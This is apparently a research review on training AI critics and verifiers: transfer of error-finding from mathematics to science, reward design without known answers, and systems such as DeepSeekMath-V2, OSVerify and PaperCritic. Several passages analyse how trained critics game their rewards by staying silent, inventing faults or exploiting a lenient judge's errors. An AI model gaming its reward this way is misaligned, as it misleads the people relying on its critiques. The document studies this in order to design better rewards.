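The paper reports that training on mathematics improved performance in science by 8.6 points, but the gain in mathematics was probably only about 2 points. The reported mathematics score of 64.5% would make that gain half as large as the one in science, but the five mathematics tests in the paper's more detailed results average 62.5%.

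The gain in science is also uneven. It comes mostly from MMLU-STEM, a set of exam questions on which the score rose from 42.1% to 64.7%. The score rose less on ARC-C, another science test, from 85.2% to 90.1%, and fell from 31.1% to 29.5% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

The untrained model's 42.1% on MMLU-STEM is surprisingly low. If half of the solutions were right to begin with, a critic that approved everything would score about 50%. The untrained model must have been turning some right answers into wrong ones, and part of SCRIT's improvement may have come from doing this less often. SCRIT also repaired more errors, as its score rose from 27.4% to 50.7% on a set containing only wrong solutions to MMLU-STEM questions.

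On GPQA, training seems mainly to have made SCRIT more willing to object. It corrected more of the wrong solutions than the untrained model did (25.3% compared with 16.3%), but its score on the balanced mix of right and wrong solutions fell slightly. If the wrong solutions in the two sets were about equally hard, SCRIT must also have made more of the right solutions wrong. A critic with the same tendency would find more flaws in research papers but also raise more spurious objections.

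The version trained on 10,000 science critiques scored 6 points higher in science than the one trained on mathematics, which had far more examples. At least for questions like these, a developer who wants a critic for science would do better to collect critiques of scientific work than to rely on transfer from mathematics.

Tang and colleagues also had the model plant errors in correct mathematics solutions and trained a critic to find them. With all the data, this critic averaged 49.0% across three kinds of test, compared with 58.3% for SCRIT and 53.0% for the untrained model. The planted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. Contractors had planted more varied bugs for CriticGPT, so the problem may be model-written errors rather than planted errors in general.

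### Finding an error or solving the problem

SCRIT's score depends on the final answer, so it reflects both the ability to solve problems and the ability to find errors. Suppose a solution to a chemistry question reaches answer B. A critic could ignore the reasoning, solve the question itself, get C, and reject the solution. It would earn full credit without finding the faulty step. This shortcut is much less useful for a research paper, because a critic cannot work out from the text what result the invented study would have had with fair tuning.

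Training a model to write critiques can make it better at solving problems. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o critique 50,000 answers taken from educational websites, many of them wrong. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, to write these critiques. Its accuracy at answering questions rose from 31.0% to 39.4% on GPQA and from 39.3% to 47.5% on MMLU-Pro. It averaged 57.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for a copy trained to imitate GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions.

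These gains are in solving problems, and about a third of the training questions came from subjects other than mathematics. When Wang and colleagues had models critique and revise their own answers, the models did worse than when they answered directly. The models missed real errors and flagged correct solutions. A model can therefore learn a lot from critiques and still be unreliable at critiquing its own work.

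RefCritic gives a better view of critique itself, because a separate model revises the answers and that model stays the same whichever critic advises it. Tang and colleagues trained RefCritic only on mathematics and then tested it on GPQA and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. In the voting test, the critic discarded the solutions it judged wrong before a majority vote among those that were left. These are the percentages of correct answers:

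| Test | Base model | No critic | Untrained critic | RefCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, revised answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 18.9 | 20.9 | 22.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, revised answers | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 51.0 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| GPQA, revised answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| GPQA, revised answers | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 58.7 | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| GPQA, voting | Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 22.7 | 24.3 |
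| GPQA, voting | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 61.6 | 60.6 | 65.1 |

The last two columns give the fairest measure of what the training added, because both critics came from the same base model. RefCritic did better in every row, by 0.5 to 4.5 points. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the corresponding gains in revised answers were 6.7 and 6.3 points. So some of the skill carried over to science and programming, but in most of these tests the gain was less than half as large as in mathematics.

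This is probably the best evidence that skill at critique transfers from mathematics to other subjects, but it has gaps. RefCritic was compared with an untrained critic rather than one trained equally on other material, so practice at writing long, careful answers may explain part of the difference. RefCritic could also have solved a question itself and steered the second model toward its answer. For the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues removed examples that gave away solutions, but the later reward for correct revisions could have encouraged such hints again.

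### Training on logic and testing on mathematics

Chi and Wang (2026) provide evidence in the opposite direction, from logic to mathematics, in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. They trained a critic on formal logic and tested it on ProcessBench. A program first built a correct chain of deductions, such as "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird, so Pip lays eggs". It then changed one step so that it didn't follow from the earlier ones, and derived all the later steps from the false conclusion. Chi and Wang then translated the chains into ordinary prose. Because the program inserted the first error, its location was certain and nobody had to label it.

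Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 of 4.1 on ProcessBench. It reached 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The improvement suggests that practice at checking whether a step follows can help in a new subject. But the improvement may come largely from learning what the task requires, since the model started near zero and Chi and Wang did not include a control that learned only the format. The final score is still very low, about the same as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct reached with a prompt alone.

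The same study contains some evidence of transfer from mathematics to logic. Models chose the best of eight answers to logic questions, and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7%. Two versions adapted to mathematics averaged 61.0% and 60.1%, close to the 61.5% of a version trained on the logic chains. However, the mathematical versions probably differ from the ordinary model in more than their training as critics, and they did slightly worse than it on FOLIO, one of the seven logic tests.

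Chi and Wang also tested larger models on 100 of their logic chains, each with 7 to 10 steps, without training them:

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |

They conclude that locating the first error takes more than judging single steps. But much of the gap for the two best models could come from mistakes compounding across steps. If the first error is in the fourth step, a critic has to judge four steps correctly to find it. At 86.6% accuracy per step, and assuming mistakes are independent, it would succeed 56% of the time (0.866⁴), close to GPT-5's actual score. For Gemini 3.1, the same calculation gives 78%. The calculation fits Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 less well, since Kimi judged more steps correctly but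 located far fewer first errors.

False objections would be a greater problem in a research paper, where they can compound because a critic reads hundreds of sentences and may wrongly object to any of the sound ones. A small improvement in judging single statements could therefore matter a great deal if it carried over from mathematics.

### Shared methods and shared topics

Even within mathematics, training a model on one kind of problem helps it more with some kinds than with others. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) compared two ways training problems can resemble test problems, by topic and by reasoning approach. They wrote 2,000 problems in probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting). Half of the problems in each topic called for double counting, or counting the same collection in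 two ways. The other half called for finding a quantity that stays the same while other things change.

For example, to test probability problems solved by double counting, the researchers trained one copy of a model on combinatorics problems solved by the same method and another on probability problems solved by the other method. Each of the four groups of problems served as the test in turn. Across five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, training on the same method beat training on the same topic by an average of 10.8 percentage points. On a second set of 800 problems, with different topics and methods, the advantage was 14.3 points. Training on the same method was better in all 40 comparisons, even though problems that shared a topic were more similar in wording.

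One model, Qwen3-4B, did worse after training on the same topic with the wrong method than it did with no training. Several of the other models solved almost none of the problems before training, so some of their improvement may have come from learning how to present an answer. But that skill would have helped both copies, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them.

These results concern solving problems, not finding errors. If critique works the same way, training a critic on mathematics should help most where a paper calls for the same kind of reasoning, whatever its subject. Checking whether 28 whole-number ratings in a psychology experiment can average 5.19 resembles a number theory problem. Judging the unfair tuning in the invented study takes hardly any mathematics, so the training should help less there. Probability problems share vocabulary with a paper's statistics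 section, but they might not teach a critic to look for other causes of a result.

A second obstacle lies in what a critic learns to treat as an error. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained process reward models using only the final answers to mathematics problems, on the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is. The model estimates the chance that an error has occurred by each point in a solution, and the method combines these estimates into one, giving more weight to the higher ones:

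combined estimate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where each weight wᵢ is proportional to e^(pᵢ/α)

p₁ to pₙ are the estimates, the weights add up to 1, and a smaller α gives more weight to the highest estimates. With estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and α = 1, the combined estimate is about 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.40. With α = 0.2 it rises to about 0.87, so one suspicious point is almost enough for the whole solution to be judged wrong.

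This suits a derivation, but a critic that brought the weakest-link principle to papers would reject nearly all of them over minor errors.

The models that Jia and colleagues trained also did much worse on problems unlike those in their training data, which came from GSM8K and MATH. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B version scored an F1 of 65.7 on GSM8K but 19.9 on Omni-MATH. Omni-MATH's harder problems account for some of this drop. A smaller Llama model with the same training scored lower on GSM8K (48.4) but higher on Omni-MATH (29.4), so how well the skill transfers also depends on the model being trained.

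### How far the measured transfer reaches

*Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) claims more broadly that general reasoning ability does not transfer to scientific argument. It tested models from 2025 but did not vary how much mathematical training they had, so it cannot show what that training contributes. A model that argues badly about science might have done even worse without its mathematical training. OpenAI's o3 also did well on several of the paper's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a general failure to transfer. The results are evidence that those models had weaknesses in scientific argument, but they are not enough to support the claim about transfer.

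The training tests support only the claim that mathematical training can improve a critic's performance on short questions with known answers, especially in physics, chemistry and programming. The gains are usually smaller than in mathematics and are close to zero in subjects such as history and philosophy. SCRIT's large gain on MMLU-STEM is an exception, but that benchmark also uses short questions in scientific and technical subjects.

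None of the studies scored a critic on a research paper, and their tests leave out most of what makes a paper difficult to judge. A multiple-choice question defines the problem and includes the right answer among a few options. The solutions used to train VersaPRM averaged about six steps, and none was longer than 2,048 tokens. The weaker version of RefCritic was trained with a length limit of about 8,000 tokens, too short for the average paper in SPOT even without its figures.

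## What does missing ground truth do to the training of a critic?

Most of the critics described so far learned from a known final answer or a known first error, but research papers have neither. A developer who trains a critic on papers still has to choose which objections to reward, and a poor choice can teach the critic to stay silent or to invent faults.

### Why a critic might stay silent or invent faults

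A small model shows how both can happen. It is an illustration, not the reward of any real system. A critic earns 1 point when the scorer accepts an objection and loses c points when the scorer rejects it. If it does not object, it earns nothing. When the chance of acceptance is p, an objection earns on average:

p − c × (1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 0.25, the threshold is 0.2. If the scorer had a complete list of a paper's errors, the critic would do best to raise every objection that was more than 20% likely to be right.

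Now suppose the list contains only a fifth of the genuine errors, and the scorer marks objections to unlisted errors as false, as SPOT does. The critic cannot tell which errors are listed, so even an objection that is certainly right has only a 20% chance of acceptance and scores zero on average. An objection that is 90% likely to be right has an 18% chance and loses 0.025 points on average. The critic therefore learns to stay silent even when nearly all of its objections would have been right.

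A smaller penalty only partly helps. With c = 0.05, the threshold drops to about 4.8%, and the critic would again raise objections it was fairly sure of. But a list of errors usually omits some types more than others. If it includes half of the wrong equations but only 2% of the missing controls, the critic learns to report wrong equations and never mention a missing control. Its skill would then appear not to extend to experimental design, when the reward had trained it not to report those errors.

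Replacing the list with a lenient judge causes the opposite problem. Suppose a language model judges whether each objection is right and accepts 30% of the false ones. With c = 0.25, a false objection earns 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.125 points on average. Ten of them earn 1.25 points, more than the critic can get for one genuine error. Because even false objections raise its expected score, the critic learns to produce them.

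Raising c to 0.5 would make the average false objection lose 0.05 points. But if the critic discovers a more convincing kind that the judge accepts half the time, that kind earns 0.25 points on average, and training will make it more common.

Critics have drifted to similar extremes in practice, though for a different reason. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K problems. A second model revised its answers after reading the critiques, and the critic's reward depended only on those revised answers. When the researchers rewarded correct revisions, the critic became too conservative and encouraged the second model to leave its answers alone. They also tried giving 1 point when a wrong answer was corrected and only 0.2 when a correct answer stayed correct. This critic was too aggressive, and its advice risked turning correct answers into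 wrong ones.

Missing ground truth was not the cause, because Xi and colleagues knew every correct answer. As a remedy, they first trained the critic to judge whether the original answer was right, and only then added the reward for good revisions. Both stages need known answers, so this remedy isn't available for critiquing papers.

### Planted errors and human reviews

Researchers who plant errors in a paper have a list of those errors, but not of the flaws the paper already had. If a critic finds the planted error and two existing flaws, the scorer rejects two of its three correct objections. The critic may also learn to look for contradictions left by the edits.

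Human reviews contain objections that experts really raised, including ones about missing controls. But reviewers overlook things and are often wrong. Ryu and colleagues collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 conference submissions. Human reviewers wrote 62% of them, and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest to cover concerns that people might miss. GPT-5.4 judged that 45% of the criticisms rested on wrong or uncertain premises. Only 27% were both sound and serious enough to threaten a main claim. A critic trained to imitate all of them would learn many spurious objections.

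Experts could sort good criticisms from bad ones before training, but they agree only moderately. When three experts rated 226 criticisms, the correlation between two experts' verdicts averaged about 0.60. GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable replacement for one expert, but its verdicts can't be treated as certain.

Another option is to have people rate whole reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested such ratings at NeurIPS 2022. They padded ten reviews with useless text, such as repeated summaries, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 reviewers and senior reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version. On a 7-point scale, the padded reviews scored about half a point higher. Raters also thought the padded reviews covered the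 paper better, though the padding added no information. A critic rewarded by such ratings would learn to write longer reviews, even when it had found no additional problems.

### What authors concede

Authors know their own work better than any reviewer, and at some conferences they reply to reviews in public. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used these replies to label reviewers' comments on about 19,000 papers. A comment counted as successful if the authors agreed with it and either promised a revision or left the matter for future work.

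Authors are good at catching objections that overlook part of the paper. In a small test, 13 authors judged model-written comments on their own manuscripts. They rejected 24.2% of one model's comments by pointing to something already in the paper. Authors answered only 1.3% of human reviewers' comments this way. A judge without the whole paper could easily have accepted such comments, as the case of o3 and the porous materials suggests.

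But authors also want their papers accepted. After adjusting for the reviews' length and quality, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their papers 1.4 points lower, on the same 7-point scale, than reviews recommending acceptance. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that lack of time, community norms and the incentives of the reply period shape authors' replies.

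These incentives probably favor criticism that is easy to satisfy. An author can easily agree to test one more dataset, but has a strong reason to dispute an objection that would sink the paper. Consistent with this, one model trained to imitate successful comments added useful comments beyond those of human reviewers, but they were mostly requests for experiments on more datasets.

The labels are also unbalanced. Two annotators agreed on whether the authors had accepted a comment in 87% of 111 cases, but Cohen's kappa was 0, meaning they agreed no more often than expected by chance. Mun and colleagues prefer a measure that allows for this imbalance, and it gives 0.75. Still, the check included too few rejected comments to show that the labels identify them reliably.

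### Model judges and better revisions

A model judge can assess objections that no list or author reply covers, and it costs far less than an expert. Its main weakness is that a critic trained against it can learn to exploit its errors. Mun and colleagues trained a model to predict authors' replies, using only comments by human reviewers. They feared that it would misjudge errors typical of models, so they had another model filter model-written comments first for accuracy, tone and other qualities. That may help, but it adds a second judge with its own weaknesses.

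Developers can also score a critique by whether it leads to better work, without judging the critique itself. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, did this for five tasks, from dialog to code. A model revised its response five times using each critique, and a judge compared every revision with the original response in both orders. The critic's reward was the share of comparisons that the revisions won, with ties counting as half. If the revisions won seven of the ten comparisons and tied one, the reward was 0.75.

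Training a critic based on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat raised the score on test prompts from 70.8% to 81.1%. But the models scored 72.6% when they revised their responses with no separate critic. They can therefore get most of the score without a good critique, and the reward does not measure whether the critique is true.

This substitute would distort critiques of experiments more than critiques of essays. Suppose a critic objects that the invented study tried only 5 settings for the standard method. Rewriting can't supply results for the missing 35 settings, so the revised paper can only admit the problem or weaken its claim, and a judge might not prefer it. A false objection that prompts a clearer introduction could earn a higher reward. The reward would therefore favor pointing out flaws of presentation, which authors can fix by rewriting, over flaws of design, which may require a new experiment.

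### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks a proof

Mathematics has the same problem when there is no final answer to check. The statement to be proved is given in advance, so reaching it doesn't show that the proof is valid. In DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws.

They set out to train a verifier, a critic that reads a proof, describes its faults and gives it a score. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of these:

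- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or gap

The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts', as long as its answer followed the required format. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gave it 1, the reward was 0.5.

The experts did not list the faults, so a verifier could earn the full reward without finding them. If a proof scored 0 because it omitted a case, a verifier could object to a valid step and still be fully rewarded for giving the proof 0. It could therefore learn to recognize bad proofs while making up what was wrong with them.

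To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a fault checker, which they call a meta-verifier. Experts rated the verifier's analyses by whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and the fault checker learned to predict those ratings. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the fault checker's rating. For a proof that the experts scored 0, the possible results include:

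| Verifier's analysis | Reward for the score | Fault checker's rating | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a real fatal fault, gives 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports a real and an invented fault, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented fault, gives 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no fault, gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why the verifier needs both parts of the reward. Under its instructions, the fault checker approves any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Used alone, it would encourage the verifier to report nothing, but the experts' score takes that reward away. Together, the two parts discourage the verifier from both staying silent about faults and inventing them, without anyone having to list every error. But once the verifier has found one fatal fault that justifies the score, it has little incentive to look for another. One fatal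 fault is enough to reject a proof, but an author revising a paper would want to know about the others.

With the fault checker in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But the quality figures come from the fault checker, and the verifier had been trained to score well with the fault checker, so expert ratings might have shown a smaller gain.

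Shao and colleagues later used the two checks to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the fault checker made several assessments of each analysis that reported a problem. An analysis passed if most of its assessments confirmed it. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score passed, the proof got that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, it got a 1. The remaining proofs went to experts or were discarded. This process replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

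There is outside evidence that the verifier was useful. It supplied the rewards for training a model to write proofs. Using a large amount of computation, that model took the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition, and experts graded its proofs at 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90.

### Could a fault checker work on an experiment?

The method relies on reported faults being easier to check than to find, which Shao and colleagues argue is true of proofs. Once a verifier points to a step, the proof contains everything the fault checker needs. In an experiment, a fault can be harder to check than to find. A critic can easily object that 5 settings are too few for the standard method, but checking the objection may require running the method another 35 times.

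A fault checker for experiments would therefore need the supplementary material, code, data, and relevant literature as well as the paper, and in some cases the means to run a new test. Otherwise it would have to guess whether an objection was valid, and guessing in the critic's favor would reward spurious objections.

It would also need a rule for severity. The experts who scored proofs could use "fatal" and "minor" because one broken step can invalidate a theorem, but the severity of unequal tuning depends on the claim.

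Training the checker requires examples of real and spurious objections with reliable labels. Mun and colleagues produced spurious ones by having GPT-5 mini rewrite good comments to include plausible but false claims about the paper. When given the original comment for comparison, another model correctly identified accuracy as the quality that had been reduced in 99.2% of cases. Because these examples concern what the paper contains, they might teach a checker to catch misreadings, but they wouldn't teach it to judge whether a missing control matters.

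The verifier's reward depends on an expert score for each whole proof. Conference reviewers' soundness scores are the closest equivalent for papers, but they don't always reflect how sound the study's design is. Without a dependable overall score, nothing would penalize a critic that found no fault in a flawed study.

Programs can already check whether some objections are correct, such as a claim that a p-value was miscalculated. But if developers rewarded the critic only for objections of this kind, training would improve it mainly where skill from mathematics should already help.

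### Limiting false rejections

A critic can be useful without getting every judgment right, provided its users know how often it rejects good work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems that produce more candidate solutions than experts can read. Few of the candidates are valid, and rejecting a valid one could mean losing a discovery. The verifier should therefore reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a set share of the valid ones, such as 5%.

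Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate solutions are valid. A verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones passes 19 to the experts. If it rejects 38.4% of the invalid ones, the experts also read 604 invalid candidates, or about 33 candidates in total for each valid solution. If it rejects 70.4% of the invalid ones, they read about 16 for each valid solution.

Those two percentages are results from a set of Putnam problems. The lower one comes from having a model judge each solution 16 times and counting its votes. The higher one comes from OSVerify, the system that Nie and colleagues built, which separates finding errors from checking them:

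- A proposer examines the whole solution and then smaller parts of it, and lists anything that might be wrong.
- A validator receives the full solution and one proposed error at a time. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times.
- The system rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" votes for any single error reaches a threshold.

The table shows the percentage of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. All three methods used the open model gpt-oss-120b.

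| Problems | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify, competition level | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| First Proof, research level | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

To train the validator, Nie and colleagues treated every error proposed for a valid solution as a false alarm. Because an error proposed for an invalid solution might not be real either, they had a model with access to the correct answer examine each one five times, and kept only those it judged "substantial" at least three times. Without this screening, the share of invalid Putnam solutions rejected fell from 89.6% to 84.8%.

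The researchers chose each threshold using the same solutions they then reported on, so the 5% limit in the table is not guaranteed to hold on new solutions. The sets are also small. First Proof has 35 valid solutions, so the limit allows only one false rejection.

A separate test comes closer to guaranteeing that OSVerify rarely rejects valid solutions. The researchers ran it on 100 other Putnam solutions known to be valid and set the rejection threshold so that at most one scored above it. If a threshold rejected 5% or more of valid solutions, the chance of seeing at most one rejection in a sample of 100 would be less than 4%. Allowing two would raise that chance to about 12%, above the 10% risk the researchers were willing to take. They can therefore be at least 90% confident that the threshold rejects no more than 5% of valid solutions. On new problems, OSVerify rejected 2 of 50 valid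 solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. To meet the same limit, voting needed a threshold at which it rejected nothing.

This guarantee applies only when the new valid solutions resemble the 100 used to set the threshold. A threshold set on competition proofs might reject many more valid proofs in research mathematics, where the arguments are less familiar. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the fault the system reports is the real one, or how many invalid solutions it catches, so a verifier that passed every solution would satisfy it.

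The labels also have to be right, and even in mathematics they sometimes aren't. Nie and colleagues re-examined Hard2Verify, which experts had labeled step by step, and changed five of the 42 solutions labeled valid to invalid. One of the five, about a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, claimed that every dividing line must run all the way across the large rectangle, which is false if one wide rectangle sits above two squares.

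The definition of a substantial error also differs between the three sets. The validator is told to accept a proof sketch for First Proof problems, even if a difficult derivation is missing, but to require the full argument for Hard2Verify. When Nie and colleagues used OSVerify to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, it found mistakes in every one, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revision, but a filter that rejected any paper with a confirmed mistake would have rejected all 11. Nie and colleagues do not report how many of OSVerify's objections to these papers were false.

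All of their benchmarks are mathematical, but the way they set the threshold could suit empirical research because it requires only a collection of sound studies, not a list of errors. Somebody would have to assemble perhaps 100 such studies in a given field, experts would have to agree on what "sound" means there, and the resulting limit would apply only to similar studies. If the validator couldn't distinguish serious objections from harmless ones, the threshold would rise until the system rejected almost no studies, sound or flawed.

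## What do critics trained on research papers learn?

Training a critic on papers requires a reward that works without a complete list of flaws and doesn't encourage the critic to stay silent or invent faults. Ryu and colleagues attempted this in 2026 with PaperCritic, whose reward combines an incomplete list of good criticisms with model judges that assess every objection.

### What counts as a good objection

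Seven AI researchers first rated criticisms of papers in their own fields and explained their ratings in interviews. All of them gave low ratings to criticisms with false premises and high ratings to those that threatened a main claim. This led to two criteria for a good objection:

- **Correct premises:** a model scores the objection 0 if an important premise is false, 1 if it can't tell, and 2 if every important premise is true. Only a 2 passes.
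- **A real threat to a main claim:** a model scores how directly the objection concerns the claim and how much damage it would do if true, each from 0 to 3. Both scores must be at least 2.

An objection fails if even one of its premises is false. Suppose a critic of the invented study objects that the standard method was tuned over only 5 settings and that the paper omits the number of models trained. The first claim is true, but line 1 gives the number of models, so the whole objection fails.

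An objection that a paper lacks some piece of evidence has a correct premise if the paper does lack it. Missing controls therefore count, although they have no location in the text and SPOT's filters would have removed most of them. However, the researchers excluded criticisms that cite other work, which left out some of the objections that depend most on knowing the literature.

GPT-5.4 labeled all 23,215 criticisms in the dataset by these criteria. It judged that 45% failed the first criterion, soundness, because 25.9% had a false premise and 19.1% had a premise it couldn't verify. Of the criticisms with correct premises, 94.6% were closely enough related to a main claim but only 49.2% were serious enough, so most of those that failed were relevant but too minor.

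### How far experts agree on the labels

The three experts who checked a sample of these labels were doctoral students, and their sample came from only seven papers. The table gives the average correlations between two students' ratings and between a student's and GPT-5.4's:

| Judgment | Between students | Student and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct premises | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| Link to a main claim | 0.606 | 0.611 |
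| Severity | 0.557 | 0.563 |
| Good on both criteria | 0.597 | 0.624 |

The students agreed least about severity, which was also a common reason for rejecting the labels in Tampered ML.

Specialists in other sciences have similar disagreements. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of scientists rated 908 criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but on its significance only 59.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28 for correctness, partly because the scientists considered most criticisms correct and so were likely to agree by chance. The same paper cites experiments at the NeurIPS conference in 2014 and 2021, where two committees reviewed some of the same submissions. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

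PaperCritic's labels may also be biased toward GPT-5.2, which wrote 38% of the criticisms, because its close relative GPT-5.4 judged all of them. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.4 considered about 52% of GPT-5.2's criticisms good, but only 12% of those by human reviewers. Scientists who rated reviews of Nature-family papers also preferred GPT-5.2's criticisms, but by a much smaller margin. They considered 60.0% of them correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer and 36.2% for the worst.

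GPT-5.4 may favor criticisms that resemble its own. But conference reviewers may also be less careful than journal reviewers, and GPT-5.2 was told to focus on the papers' main contributions. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the students separately on human-written and model-written criticisms would help settle this, but the published correlations combine the two.

GPT-5.2 wrote 73% of the good criticisms on the list, so recall on this dataset largely measures whether a critic raises the concerns that GPT-5.2 would raise.

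### The reward for one review

PaperCritic starts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It first learns to imitate the good criticisms, then improves through reinforcement learning, where smaller models replace GPT-5.4 as judges. One, trained on GPT-5.4's verdicts, checks the premises. Another judges the threat to the claim and compares each objection with the list.

Suppose the list has five good criticisms of the invented study, and the critic raises six objections:

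| Objection | Good? | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| The new method had eight times as many settings to choose from | Yes | Yes |
| The paper doesn't correct for 20 comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| Logic puzzles can't represent language ability in general | Yes | Yes |
| The training data may have contained the puzzles, and the paper doesn't rule this out | Yes | No |
| The two groups had different numbers of models | No, false | No |
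| The paper doesn't name its statistics software | No, minor | No |

Four of the six objections are good, so precision is 4/6. They cover three of the five listed criticisms, so recall is 3/5. The reward is the F1 of the two:

2 × 0.667 × 0.6 / (0.667 + 0.6) ≈ 0.63

Omitting the bad objections would increase precision to 100% and the reward to 0.75. Omitting the good but unlisted objection about the training data would lower the reward to 0.60, so the critic benefits from including it. Under SPOT's rule, which counts unlisted objections as false, the same review would earn 0.55, and the critic could increase that to 0.60 by omitting the training data objection.

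This reduces the problem of an incomplete list but doesn't remove it. A listed objection can improve both precision and recall, while an unlisted one can improve only precision, so the critic still has a stronger incentive to look for the kinds of flaw on the list.

### What each part of the reward does

Ryu and colleagues trained further versions with parts of the reward removed or changed. The table gives these versions' scores on 100 test papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. F1 is an average over papers, so it can't be calculated directly from the other two columns.

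| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Without the list | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Without the check on premises | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Without the check on the threat to a claim | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
| Only listed objections count as correct | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |

Removing the list or the check on premises leads to failures close to the two described earlier in training, silence and invention. Without the list, nothing leads the critic to cover many problems, and it misses nearly 90% of the known ones. Without the check on premises, it finds as many known problems as the finished PaperCritic and would score slightly higher on a benchmark that measured only recall, but only about one in eight of its objections is good.

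Precision rose slightly when the reward left out the check on whether an objection threatens a claim, even though an objection must be serious to count toward precision. Each result comes from a single training run, so the rise may be chance. But it weakens the case that the check taught PaperCritic to weigh flaws. The critic may have learned which concerns are serious mainly from the list, since everything on it had already been judged serious.

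The judge of premises had to be informative, but it didn't have to be very accurate. Its scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at only 0.407. When the researchers replaced it with the same small model before training, whose scores had about zero correlation with GPT-5.4's, PaperCritic's precision fell to 20.4% and its recall to 33.6%.

### A small critic against frontier models

PaperCritic had the highest F1 of the models tested on conference papers:

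| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8 | 44.4 | 25.0 |
| PaperCritic's base model, untrained | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |

PaperCritic's advantage is in precision. Opus 5 found far more of the listed problems, so a reader willing to sort through more bad objections might prefer it. PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 12.6 points. The frontier models were given the same criteria in their instructions but weren't trained on them.

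To test whether GPT-5.4's grading favored PaperCritic, the researchers repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader. PaperCritic scored 44.4, compared with 33.3 for DeepSeek and 33.1 for Opus 5, a wider lead than under GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that PaperCritic hadn't only learned to score well with one grader. The repeat doesn't test the list, which still came from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

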